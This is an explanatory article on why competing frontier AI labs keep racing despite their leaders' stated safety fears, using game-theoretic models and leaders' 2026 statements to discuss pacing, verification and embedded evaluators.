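# Why competing AI labs keep racing despite shared safety concerns

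## The labs, the race and what they say about safety

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, with DeepSeek, ByteDance and Alibaba among the leading developers in China. These companies are racing, meaning that each advances capability about as fast as it can, even where its own staff would prefer more time for safety work. The heads of several have said that the technology could end in catastrophe and that a slower pace would be better if everyone slowed down. Economists, journalists and the labs' own employees disagree about why the labs race anyway.

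### The companies and what they compete for

OpenAI, led by chief executive Sam Altman, started the commercial race when it released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Dario Amodei, who used to work at OpenAI, is co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion in what UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) calls the largest initial public offering in history.

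Google DeepMind, part of Google's parent company Alphabet, builds Gemini, which had more than 950 million monthly users in August, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and ran it until that month. Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) reports that he stepped down amid delayed models and a series of prominent departures. He is now the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu runs the lab.

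Meta, the owner of Facebook, has had a harder time. Its technology chief admitted in January 2026 that its Llama 4 model was a "disappointment", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. xAI, Elon Musk's lab, makes the Grok models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, startled the Western labs in January 2025 with a model close to their own.

*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) lists the prizes as artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do the full range of what a human mind can do), recursive self-improvement (models that do the work of building their successors), talent, the best models, and the models that merely score best on tests. The list mixes ends with means, and in practice the labs seem to treat them as one thing. Amodei described the link at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, saying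 that more computing power makes a more capable model, and a more capable model earns more. He put Anthropic's revenue at $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025.

Customers are not loyal. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* reports an interview in which Kavukcuoglu, discussing the newest Gemini models, said people were ready to change platforms once they saw something that worked better. Inputs are also scarce. Hassabis told Semafor that memory chips were the current shortage and that something else would probably be next. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* adds processors and energy to the shortages, and quotes him on the need to balance serving customers with training new models. The labs also take researchers from one another. Hindustan Times' *Nobel-winning AI scientist John Jumper said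 he was leaving Google DeepMind* reports that Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, left for Anthropic in June 2026, days after Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Gemini, announced he was going to OpenAI.

### What the leaders have said

The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, as did two co-founders of xAI. Meta was missing from the signatories, as The Decoder pointed out, and so was Yann LeCun, then its most prominent AI scientist.

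That sentence does not mention speed. A signatory could believe extinction was a real danger and also believe that the way to avoid it was to build the technology first and build it well. Amodei later wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra months. The statement is therefore evidence of what the lab heads believed about the risk, or wanted others to think they believed, but not that they wanted to slow down.

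At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate pausing work on bigger models, so that regulators and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he answered. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) includes more of the reply, in which he recalled an old dream that the labs would collaborate in a scientific way as AGI drew near.

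In another session that week, Hassabis shared the stage with Amodei. Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away, and Amodei perhaps one or two. Hassabis thought a "slightly slower pace" than his own forecast might be good, though it would take coordination, and Amodei said he wished he had Hassabis's timeline. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, told Amodei that he could just slow down. Amodei said he couldn't, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he said, the contest would be "between me and Demis", and he was confident the two of them could work it out.

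Sources disagree about who said the most quoted line from that session. Near the end, Minton Beddoes suggested that everyone should hope for progress to take longer, and one of the two men replied, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." The World Economic Forum transcript, which was produced by speech-recognition software, attributes the line to Hassabis. Transformer attributes it to Amodei. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an economic model of the race, also attributes it to Amodei, and there it reads as if he were agreeing with Hassabis's answer about a pause. Whichever man said it was responding to the remark about slower progress. At Davos, Hassabis favoured a pause if everyone joined it. Amodei wanted more time, and he blamed rival foreign states, not Google, for the lack of it.

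Six months later, the labs' employees addressed the subject in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 of them had signed by late July, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Pacing means limiting the speed of progress, not necessarily stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that capability could then advance faster than anyone's ability to control it, and that the world may need "the option to buy time". They say the obstacle is that every company and every country "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, but they do not ask their employers to slow down now. John Schulman,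 chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, went a little further in a personal comment, saying he would like the labs to start designing these tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

In September the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace, all within nine hours of one another according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 30 November, four years to the day after ChatGPT's release, three lab leaders made further appeals. Amodei, whose company had just delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, called for binding law. Altman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and Hassabis endorsed a call for a global pact on human control. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios report, describes all three positions and notes that no new law had followed the September appeals. On the same day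 the *Financial Times* published an interview with Kavukcuoglu, who works for the same company as Hassabis, in which he said, "Being at the frontier is priority zero". Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* repeats the quote and gives Alphabet's expected spending for the year as around $205 billion.

Labs that warn about AI while racing to build it are puzzling only if their leaders mean what they say. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the extinction statement was a marketing ploy. That explanation fits a one-sentence statement, which required very little of its signatories, better than it fits a company that postpones a training run.

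### Best reply, equilibrium and hazard rate

Explanations of the race use the term *best reply* for the choice that serves a player best, given what it expects the others to do. If a lab expects a rival to release a stronger model in March and take its customers, its best reply may be to release in February. If it expects the rival to wait until autumn, it may do better to spend the spring on testing. A choice based on a wrong guess about the rival still counts as a best reply, even though it can turn out very badly.

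An *equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. It can be bad for everyone in it. When the whole crowd at a concert is standing, anyone who sits down alone can't see, so everyone stays standing, though they would all be more comfortable and see just as well if everyone sat. There can also be more than one equilibrium. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, and no driver can move a country from one to the other alone.

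Transformer describes the labs as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. At Davos, Hassabis said he would favour pausing if the others paused, which does not quite fit that description, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma would use the others' pause to pull ahead.

The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. A pump with a hazard rate of 2% a year has about a 2% chance of failing this year and, if it survives, the same chance next year. If the rate is a constant $\lambda$, the chance of no disaster in $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$, so at 2% a year the chance of a disaster within ten years is $1 - e^{-0.2}$, or about 18%.

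Fudenberg and Koh build their model on such a rate. Two firms develop a technology, and the risk depends on the more advanced firm's technology. Only development creates the risk, so it ends once both firms stop, and both keep earning from what they have built. A firm that stops alone loses ground to its rival while the risk continues. If the risk is low relative to the profit from further development, each firm prefers to continue whatever the other does, but if the risk is high enough, each would stop if and only if the other did.

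### What "rational" could mean

"Is racing rational?" runs together at least three questions, and a lab can pass on one and fail on another.

The narrowest question is whether racing makes the company worth more to its shareholders, once they allow for the chance that it ends in disaster. Connor Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, treats the financial incentive to race as strong. OpenAI and Anthropic were then both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the days after their leaders called for a slowdown. The fall shows what investors expected of slower progress in the short run, but it doesn't settle what serves an owner who holds the shares for twenty years and would lose everything, shares included, in a catastrophe.

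Racing could make a lab's shareholders rich and still fail to serve the aims its leaders profess. Amodei describes Anthropic's purpose as a middle way, which is to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed, so that its competitors have to compete on safety too. According to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), OpenAI wrote on 30 November that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it and have humanity lose control over its own future. Conversely, a leader who sincerely believes that his lab is the most careful might race even at a loss.

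Even if racing is each lab's best response to the others, the labs as a group might do better if all of them held back. What is good for the labs is also not necessarily good for the public. People outside the industry share the danger but not the profits, and they would wait longer for new medicines if the labs slowed.

Another explanation is that the race is *merely market-driven* and would go on even if nobody at a lab thought about rivals' intentions or catastrophe. On this account, customers leave for the better model, investors pay for growth, researchers go where the computing power is, and a company that slowed would shrink while others took its place. Hassabis came close to this view in February 2026 when he said of Google, "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will", quoted in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026). The leaders'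 views about safety would then explain very little, because a company whose leader acted on them would soon have a smaller share of the industry.

In principle, one can tell the strategic account from the market account. If labs race because they expect their rivals to race, credible news that the rivals had stopped should slow them. If demand drives them, a lab with no rivals would keep going as long as better models brought in more money. Fudenberg and Koh find something like this in their model, where even a lone firm advances the technology until the added danger outweighs the added profit, and two competing firms take it at least that far. Some of the progress people attribute to the race might therefore have happened without one.

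The incentives people cite for racing overlap a good deal. A lab may keep racing because it expects the others to continue whatever it does, or because it would welcome an agreement but sees no way to enforce one. It may give little weight to the danger its speed creates if most of that danger falls on other people. Being first may bring a lasting advantage, or one that competitors erase within months. A lab uses revenue and investors' money to buy the chips its next model needs, and both may depend on keeping up. Investors, recruits and rivals may see a release as a sign of strength and a delay as a sign of trouble. Some in the industry also argue that a lab has to be at the front to have any influence over the safety standards the others will follow.

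## Why expecting rivals to continue makes continuing the best reply

Suppose two labs each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to pace or race. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the payoff to the lab on the left and the second is the payoff to its rival. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
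| **Lab races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The labs face a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival paces, a lab gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. Racing is better by 1 either way, so the lab doesn't need to guess what its rival will do. Both labs race and get 2 each, though they would have gotten 3 each if both had paced.

The payoff from racing alone could fall from 4 to 2.5, perhaps because the lone racer also faces the danger it creates.

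| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **Lab races** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. If the rival races, the best reply is still to race, because 2 is more than 1. If the rival paces, the best reply is to pace, because 3 is more than 2.5. Both labs pacing is an equilibrium, and so is both labs racing.

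In a stag hunt, a lab's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Let $q$ be the probability it assigns to its rival pacing. Pacing then has an average payoff of $3q + 1(1-q) = 1 + 2q$, and racing has an average payoff of $2.5q + 2(1-q) = 2 + 0.5q$. Pacing is at least as good as racing only if $1.5q \ge 1$, so the lab should pace only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to pace. A lab that thinks its rival is equally likely to pace or race should race, even though both labs would prefer that both paced.

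The two games need different remedies. Reassurance doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because a lab certain that its rival would pace would still get 4 by racing and only 3 by pacing. The payoffs have to change. A penalty of more than 1 for racing would make pacing better whatever the rival did. Repeating the game can also make pacing the better choice, if the labs don't know which round will be the last and each answers any racing by racing in every later round. A lab that races first then gets 4 instead of 3 in that round, but 2 instead of 3 in each round afterwards. It loses overall if it values each round at more than half as much as the one before.

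In the stag hunt, each lab will pace without the threat of a penalty if it is more than two-thirds confident that the other will too. To reach that confidence, it needs evidence, which is harder to get if labs can hide what they have built. Raising the payoff for pacing alone would also help. If that payoff were 1.5 instead of 1, the required confidence would fall from two-thirds to one-half.

### What decides which game the labs are in

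The same race can take either form, depending on how large the danger is relative to the prize. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows this for two countries, though the reasoning also applies to labs. In its model, one country builds AGI first and takes the larger prize. If either hurries, both bear the added danger. The countries are equally likely to be first if they move at the same speed, but one that holds back while the other hurries has a smaller chance.

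Suppose the first prize is worth 10 and the second 2, and a country that holds back alone comes first a quarter of the time. If neither hurries, each can expect 6. Hurrying alone raises the expected prize to 8 but brings the cost of the danger. If that cost is 1, hurrying alone is worth 7, more than the 6 from mutual restraint, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is 3, it is worth only 5, and they are in a stag hunt.

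If a rival hurries, however, hurrying is the best reply no matter how great the harm, because the danger already exists and holding back only lowers the chance of being first. This assumes that one hurrying country creates the whole danger, an assumption Abraham and colleagues say they would like to relax. If a second one made things worse, holding back alone would buy some safety. In the example above, the second racer would have to add more than 2 to the harm for holding back to be worthwhile.

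*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, calculates the probability of doom above which building superintelligence alone is worse than a shared pause. If nobody builds it, everyone gets zero. A lone builder gains $W$ if its system is safe and loses $D$ if it is not, so the threshold is $W/(W+D)$. This is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad. Amodei and Musk have both given probabilities of doom of 10% or more, so the post concludes that, by their own estimates, they are probably in a stag hunt.

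That conclusion depends heavily on the ratio. A commenter on the post points out that building superintelligence soon might let an individual decision-maker live more or less forever instead of dying of old age, which would make winning worth much more to them.

The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose, so the post concludes that fear of a rival's victory can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But that fear can make it much harder to get both labs to pause. With winning worth 1, doom worth −9 and a 20% chance of doom, if losing the race is worth −1, a lab has to be about 44% sure that its rival will pause for pausing to be its best reply. If losing is worth −5, it has to be about 71% sure.

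### How much safety a team gives up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models how much caution a lab sacrifices to get ahead, which a simple choice between pacing and racing leaves out. Each of $n$ teams has a random capability between 0 and $\mu$, and its only choice is a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.

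After that, only the winner's safety matters. The winner's AI works with probability $s$, and there is a disaster with probability $1-s$. Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at $1-e$, and a disaster at 0, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. At $e=0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e=1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety $s$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of watching a rival win is worth $se$ to the team, so the expected gain is $\varepsilon se/\mu$. The cut also adds a risk of $\varepsilon$ in the $1/n$ of cases where the team would have won anyway, so the expected loss is $\varepsilon/n$. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at $s = \mu/(en)$, or at complete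 safety if that number is above 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With $\mu = 1.5$, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, $e = 1$ | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, $e = 1$ | 70% | 75% | 75% |
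| Two teams, $e = 0.5$ | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, $e = 0.5$ | 40% | 58% | 54% |

More enmity makes disaster more likely in every column. Adding teams does too, except when capability matters far more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. At $\mu = 10$ and full enmity, going from two teams to five cuts the risk of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

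In the model from the 2013 paper "Racing to the Precipice", if every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to cut its safety far enough that the runner-up won't try to overtake it. To overtake, the runner-up would need a safety level lower than the leader's by the whole gap in capability, and at some point that is too dangerous even for a team that hates to lose. With full enmity and a capability gap of 0.2, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the probability of disaster is 80%. A close race is dangerous in this case because the leader knows it is close and cuts safety to stay ahead. "Racing to the Precipice" argued that real teams were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, since nobody knew how hard AI would be. Labs that publish scores on the same tests now know a good deal more about where they stand.

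*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead models developers who copy whatever has worked for others. In a short race where ignoring safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, everyone is better off being careful once the probability of disaster is above 33%, but careful behaviour spreads only above 78%. Between these thresholds, the population drifts towards recklessness and ends up worse off. Below 33%, the gain from speed is large enough that the group as a whole does better by taking the risk.

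### When labs can watch each other and respond

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that racing makes one's opponent more likely to race. This effect requires a model in which the two sides move over time, because neither can react to the other if both choose once and simultaneously. Playing over time can also change the kind of game. In the experimental race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a single round is not a dilemma, and the whole race becomes one only because risk accumulates.

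*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can see each other's capability and change speed at any time. Unlike in Fudenberg and Koh's earlier *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that pauses can start again, and systems whose capability has outpaced safety stay dangerous while the firms wait.

Firm $i$ has capability $A_i$ and its rival has $A_j$. Until a disaster happens, the firm earns profit at the rate

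$$\pi_i = e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j},$$

where $\alpha$ measures how much its own progress helps it and $\beta$ how much its rival's progress hurts it. Since $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, both firms earn more when they advance together. Top speed is 1 and a pause is 0.

A safety threshold represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, and it rises at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can occur at a hazard rate that may grow with the firm's distance from the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

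Fudenberg and Koh compare two rules. Under the racing rule, both firms always go at top speed. Under the pacing rule, firms that are level with each other and with the threshold advance at speed $g$, so they never run a risk. A firm that is behind always races to catch up, while the one in front chooses when to wait.

Take a case with a constant hazard $\lambda$ above the threshold, a discount rate $r = 0.10$ a year, $\alpha - \beta = 0.04$ and $g = 0.5$. The firms start level with each other and with the threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at $0.5 \times 0.04 = 0.02$ a year, so in multiples of current yearly profit each firm is worth

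$$\frac{1}{0.10 - 0.02} = 12.5.$$

If both race, profits grow twice as fast, but the hazard works like extra discounting:

$$\frac{1}{0.10 - 0.04 + \lambda}.$$

At a hazard of 0.01 joint racing is worth 14.3, and at 0.03 it is worth 11.1. The two are equal at 0.02.

This comparison shows which outcome the firms would choose if they could choose together. It is not yet a test for equilibrium, because each firm controls only its own speed. For a constant hazard, the equilibrium cutoffs that Fudenberg and Koh derive are $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$:

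| Hazard | Which rules are equilibria | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Only racing | Below 0.02 |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing | From 0.02 to $0.5\alpha$ |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Only pacing | Above $0.5\alpha$ |

The lower cutoff equals the break-even for a reason specific to this model. A firm that breaks away and races alone sets the frontier, so it faces the same hazard as if both raced and earns at least as much. It can therefore secure the value of joint racing without anyone's consent, and no promise to pace will hold if that value is above 12.5.

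The upper cutoff depends on $\alpha$ itself, not just on the difference of 0.04. It is 0.05 when $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\beta = 0.06$, but 0.03 when $\alpha = 0.06$ and $\beta = 0.02$. The cutoff comes from the choice facing a firm that is slightly ahead and level with the threshold, when its rival will race regardless. By slowing to speed $g$, the firm gives up $(1-g)\alpha$ of yearly profit growth but avoids the hazard for a while. Its rival moves at full speed either way, so $\beta$ does not affect its choice. When both firms slow down, each also avoids some of the damage from the other's progress, so mutual restraint is worthwhile at a lower hazard than unilateral restraint.

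A lab that slows down alone may lose only a little. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing a rival that always races gets a payoff of 0.3448 by racing at once and 0.3396 by slowing until the rival catches up. The leader races even though slowing would reduce its payoff by only 1.5%.

For the middle region, take $\alpha = 0.10$, $\beta = 0.06$ and a hazard of 0.03. If each firm had to fix its speed permanently at the start, each would get 12.5 if both paced and 11.1 if both raced. If only one raced, it would get 16.7 and the other would get 7.1. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, but pacing becomes an equilibrium when the firms can respond to each other. If one firm starts racing, its rival immediately does the same, so the first firm gets 11.1 instead of 16.7, which is less than the 12.5 it would have got by pacing. If a firm promised to pace no matter what its rival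 did, the rival would have a reason to race, since it would get 16.7 instead of 12.5.

Knowing what rivals have built helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model but is usually harmful in Armstrong and colleagues' model. This is because Armstrong's teams learn how close the race is and then choose once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can punish a rival for speeding up. Real labs are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms because they make the same kind of decision with every new AI model, unless one of them expects its next model to settle the race.

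Whether pacing is possible depends on how dangerous racing is. In the worked case, racing is the only equilibrium if the chance of disaster is 10% over ten years, a hazard of about 0.011 a year. A 25% chance over ten years, or about 0.029 a year, is enough to make pacing possible. The parameters are illustrative, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight, but two leaders who both sincerely fear a catastrophe could still estimate risks on opposite sides of the threshold for pacing.

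Even when pacing is an equilibrium, firms may already be too far ahead to reach it. Firms that have passed the threshold have to stop until safety catches up, and they still face the hazard while they wait. In the worked case with a hazard of 0.03, waiting is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 2.6 years. Firms that would have to wait longer keep racing even under the pacing rule. At a hazard of 0.10, they would wait for up to about nine years. Faster safety research shortens the wait. It also lowers both cutoffs, because firms that pace give up less growth. At $g = 0.75$, the lower cutoff is 0.01 instead of 0.02.

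### The assumptions behind the three regions

Fudenberg and Koh's two firms have the same profit function, and either can catch up if the other waits. When players are unequal, one can hold back while the other races. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint about states, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give one player a head start and let the cost of losing control of AI exceed the value of winning. Under some of these conditions, the front-runner pauses because it is likely to win anyway and has a lot to lose, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. The incentive to race is strongest when the two are nearly level. Inequality may also make the race safer. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated races in which a few developers had far more competitors than the rest,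 and found unsafe development less common than when everyone competed with everyone.

Assuming only two labs is also a simplification. With five labs, one that keeps racing is enough to push the frontier past the threshold, and the other four have to decide whether to try to catch up.

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about profit, and in a disaster they lose only their future earnings. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted any of the harm to society. Lab leaders who mean what they say about extinction should therefore be more willing to hold back than these firms. A leader who badly wants his own lab to win, and not only for the profits, would be less willing. Armstrong and colleagues call this motive enmity, and Fudenberg and Koh's model has no equivalent.

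The model leaves out development costs, which are huge for real labs. Adding costs that rise with speed would make racing less attractive relative to pacing, provided that a slower lab could still cover its expenses.

Finally, safety improves at a steady rate that the firms can't change. If safety researchers need more capable models to learn from, as Amodei said in 2023, slower progress on capabilities could also slow progress on safety, and waiting would help less. Both firms also know exactly where the threshold is. Real labs have no known threshold, and a lab that believes it is far below the threshold will see no reason to slow down, even if its rival has already stopped.

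## Why labs that would rather slow down together do not simply agree to

Even if the labs are in a stag hunt, where each would stop if the others did, reaching an agreement can be difficult. Each lab must first believe that its rivals would stop, and then be able to check that they have. US competition law may forbid the agreement. Developers who never signed it, especially those in China, can also continue.

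### Finding out that a rival has stopped

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops can't start again. Suppose one of the two firms has already stopped. By working a little longer, the other raises all its later profit by some percentage, but a disaster might cost it everything. It therefore continues as long as

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial t_i} > \lambda,$$

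where $\pi$ is its yearly profit, $t_i$ is its level of technology and $\lambda$ is the hazard rate. If another month of work would permanently raise profit by 2% and carry a 1% chance of disaster, the firm goes on. If the chance is 3%, it stops. The discount rate drops out because the gain and the loss apply to the same stream of future profit.

When both firms see each other's decisions immediately, this rule sets an upper limit on how far they develop the technology. That limit is the point at which two equally advanced firms would each stop if it expected the other to stop. Either firm can safely stop there, because its rival will see the stop and have nothing to gain by going on alone. The lower limit is the point at which a lone firm would stop.

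The gap between floor and ceiling depends on how the firms compete. In one example, they use the technology to cut production costs, and the floor is 0.51 on the model's scale and the ceiling is 0.59, so rivalry adds little. In another, they compete for shares of a prize, and with one set of Fudenberg and Koh's values the floor is about 1.9 and the ceiling about 3.5.

Even with perfect observation, the firms don't stop at the point they would choose together. With the same profit function as in the September model, each firm stops when the hazard reaches $\alpha$, but together they would rather stop at $\alpha - \beta$.

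Now suppose that proof of a stop takes time to arrive. Until it does, the firm that stopped first loses business to a rival that is still improving, and it remains exposed to the danger the rival creates. Fudenberg and Koh work through a very dangerous case, with $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.25$, a discount rate of 0.1 and a hazard of 1. If the unit of time is a year, that hazard means a 63% chance of disaster in the first year. In multiples of current yearly profit, the outcomes are worth:

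| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both stop at once | 10 |
| It stops first, and proof takes one year on average | 4.7 |
| Both race forever | 1.18 |
| It stops first, and proof takes 20 years on average | 1.07 |
| It stops first, and the rival never finds out | 0.74 |

If proof takes longer than 15 years on average, a firm does better to race than to stop first, even though racing forever makes disaster certain. Endless racing is then an equilibrium, but so is stopping together. With a hazard of 0.12, $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\beta = 0.06$, the threshold is eight years.

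Those are long delays for an industry that releases models every few months. A lab can announce a pause in an afternoon, but the lag in the model lasts until its rival has conclusive evidence, and proving that no secret training run is under way could take much longer. Still, if two labs were certain of each other's good sense, they would race forever only if the lag were very long. With a shorter lag they would eventually stop, but each would like to stop second, so both would continue past the ceiling for a while. When detection is fast, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag.

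All this assumes that the danger ends when development ends. If finished systems stay dangerous, stopping doesn't remove the existing risk, and a firm should stop only when the proportional gain in profit falls to $\lambda'/(r+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the hazard and $\lambda'$ is the rate at which further progress raises it. Take a firm that gains 8% from each step, with $r = 0.1$ and $\lambda' = 0.02$. It stops if the hazard is 0.1, which puts the threshold at 10%, but continues if the hazard is 0.3, which lowers the threshold to 5%. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect.

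Their September paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, adds a different kind of delay. Labs have more capable models internally than the public can see. Fudenberg and Koh assume that internal capability becomes visible, and starts to produce profit and risk, only after a deployment lag. A longer lag lets a firm that secretly breaks a pacing arrangement build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

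In the same model's worked case, where the hazard is 0.03, pacing together is worth 12.5 and racing alone forever is worth 16.7. If the rival's response takes effect $T$ years after the secret racer starts to profit, breaking away is worth $16.7 - 5.6e^{-0.06T}$, which is better than pacing only if $T$ is above about 4.8 years. At a hazard of 0.021, just above the lowest at which pacing can survive, a delay of five months is enough to make breaking away better. Secrecy inside the labs therefore matters most where the case for pacing is already marginal.

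### Believing that a rival would stop

Fudenberg and Koh next drop the assumption that each firm knows its rival is rational. The rival may instead be a "crazy type" that never stops, whatever it sees. A rational lab would behave the same way if its leader thought the danger was close to zero.

Two firms can stop in two ways. They can stop together on a known date, or one can go first and hope that the other follows. Going first is the bigger gamble, because the first firm carries the cost of the delay even if its rival is rational. Take the very dangerous case again, with an average detection lag of two years. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then divide a firm's belief in its rival's rationality into three zones:

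| Probability that the rival is rational | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | They never stop, and disaster is certain |
| 9% to 17% | They may all stop at once, or never stop |
| Above 17% | They can still stop at once, and are unlikely to race forever |

In the top zone, the chance that two rational firms race forever has an upper limit, which is about 4% if each firm thinks the other is as likely to be rational as not.

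Faster detection can make it harder for firms to stop together. A firm due to stop on the agreed date can keep working for a while and wait for proof that its rival has stopped. When detection is slow, waiting means a long period of danger for both firms. Fast detection makes waiting much less dangerous, so each firm would rather wait, and the joint stop fails. Stopping first, however, becomes more attractive as detection speeds up, because a rational rival follows sooner.

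At a belief of about 8%, stopping together is possible if the average lag is above roughly 2.3 years. If the lag is between about seven months and 2.3 years, rational firms race forever in every equilibrium. Below about seven months, going first is worth the risk, so they no longer race forever.

These probabilities are low because the danger is so extreme that even a small chance of ending it justifies a gamble. In the milder case, with a hazard of 0.12 and a one-year lag, neither firm ever stops unless it thinks its rival is at least 40% likely to be rational, and there is no middle zone. Monitoring cannot make up for a complete lack of trust, because a firm that is sure its rival will never stop gains nothing from learning quickly that the rival hasn't stopped.

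### What embedded evaluators can verify

Amodei's September plan for pacing starts with the need for proof, so he asks every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models. He names METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, as a suitable evaluator, and compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where officials sometimes work inside the bank.

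Someone with that kind of access could find out whether a lab has started a training run it promised to postpone, whether its researchers already use a model the public hasn't seen, and whether a required test took place. The slow arrival of this information causes the problem in both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers. But the information can help a rival only if the evaluators are free to pass it on, and a lab has commercial reasons to limit what they disclose.

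Evaluators can't establish that a lab will still hold back in six months, when a competitor may have overtaken it, though a clean record might make that easier to believe. They also can't settle whether a model is safe enough to train further. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports compulsory evaluators but expects disputes over judgement calls about whether to block a model, given the current state of risk assessment science. Evaluators inside Anthropic also learn nothing about a secret project at another lab.

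Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September without waiting for anyone else. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman then announced OpenAI would allow them too. Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with some evaluators by the end of November.

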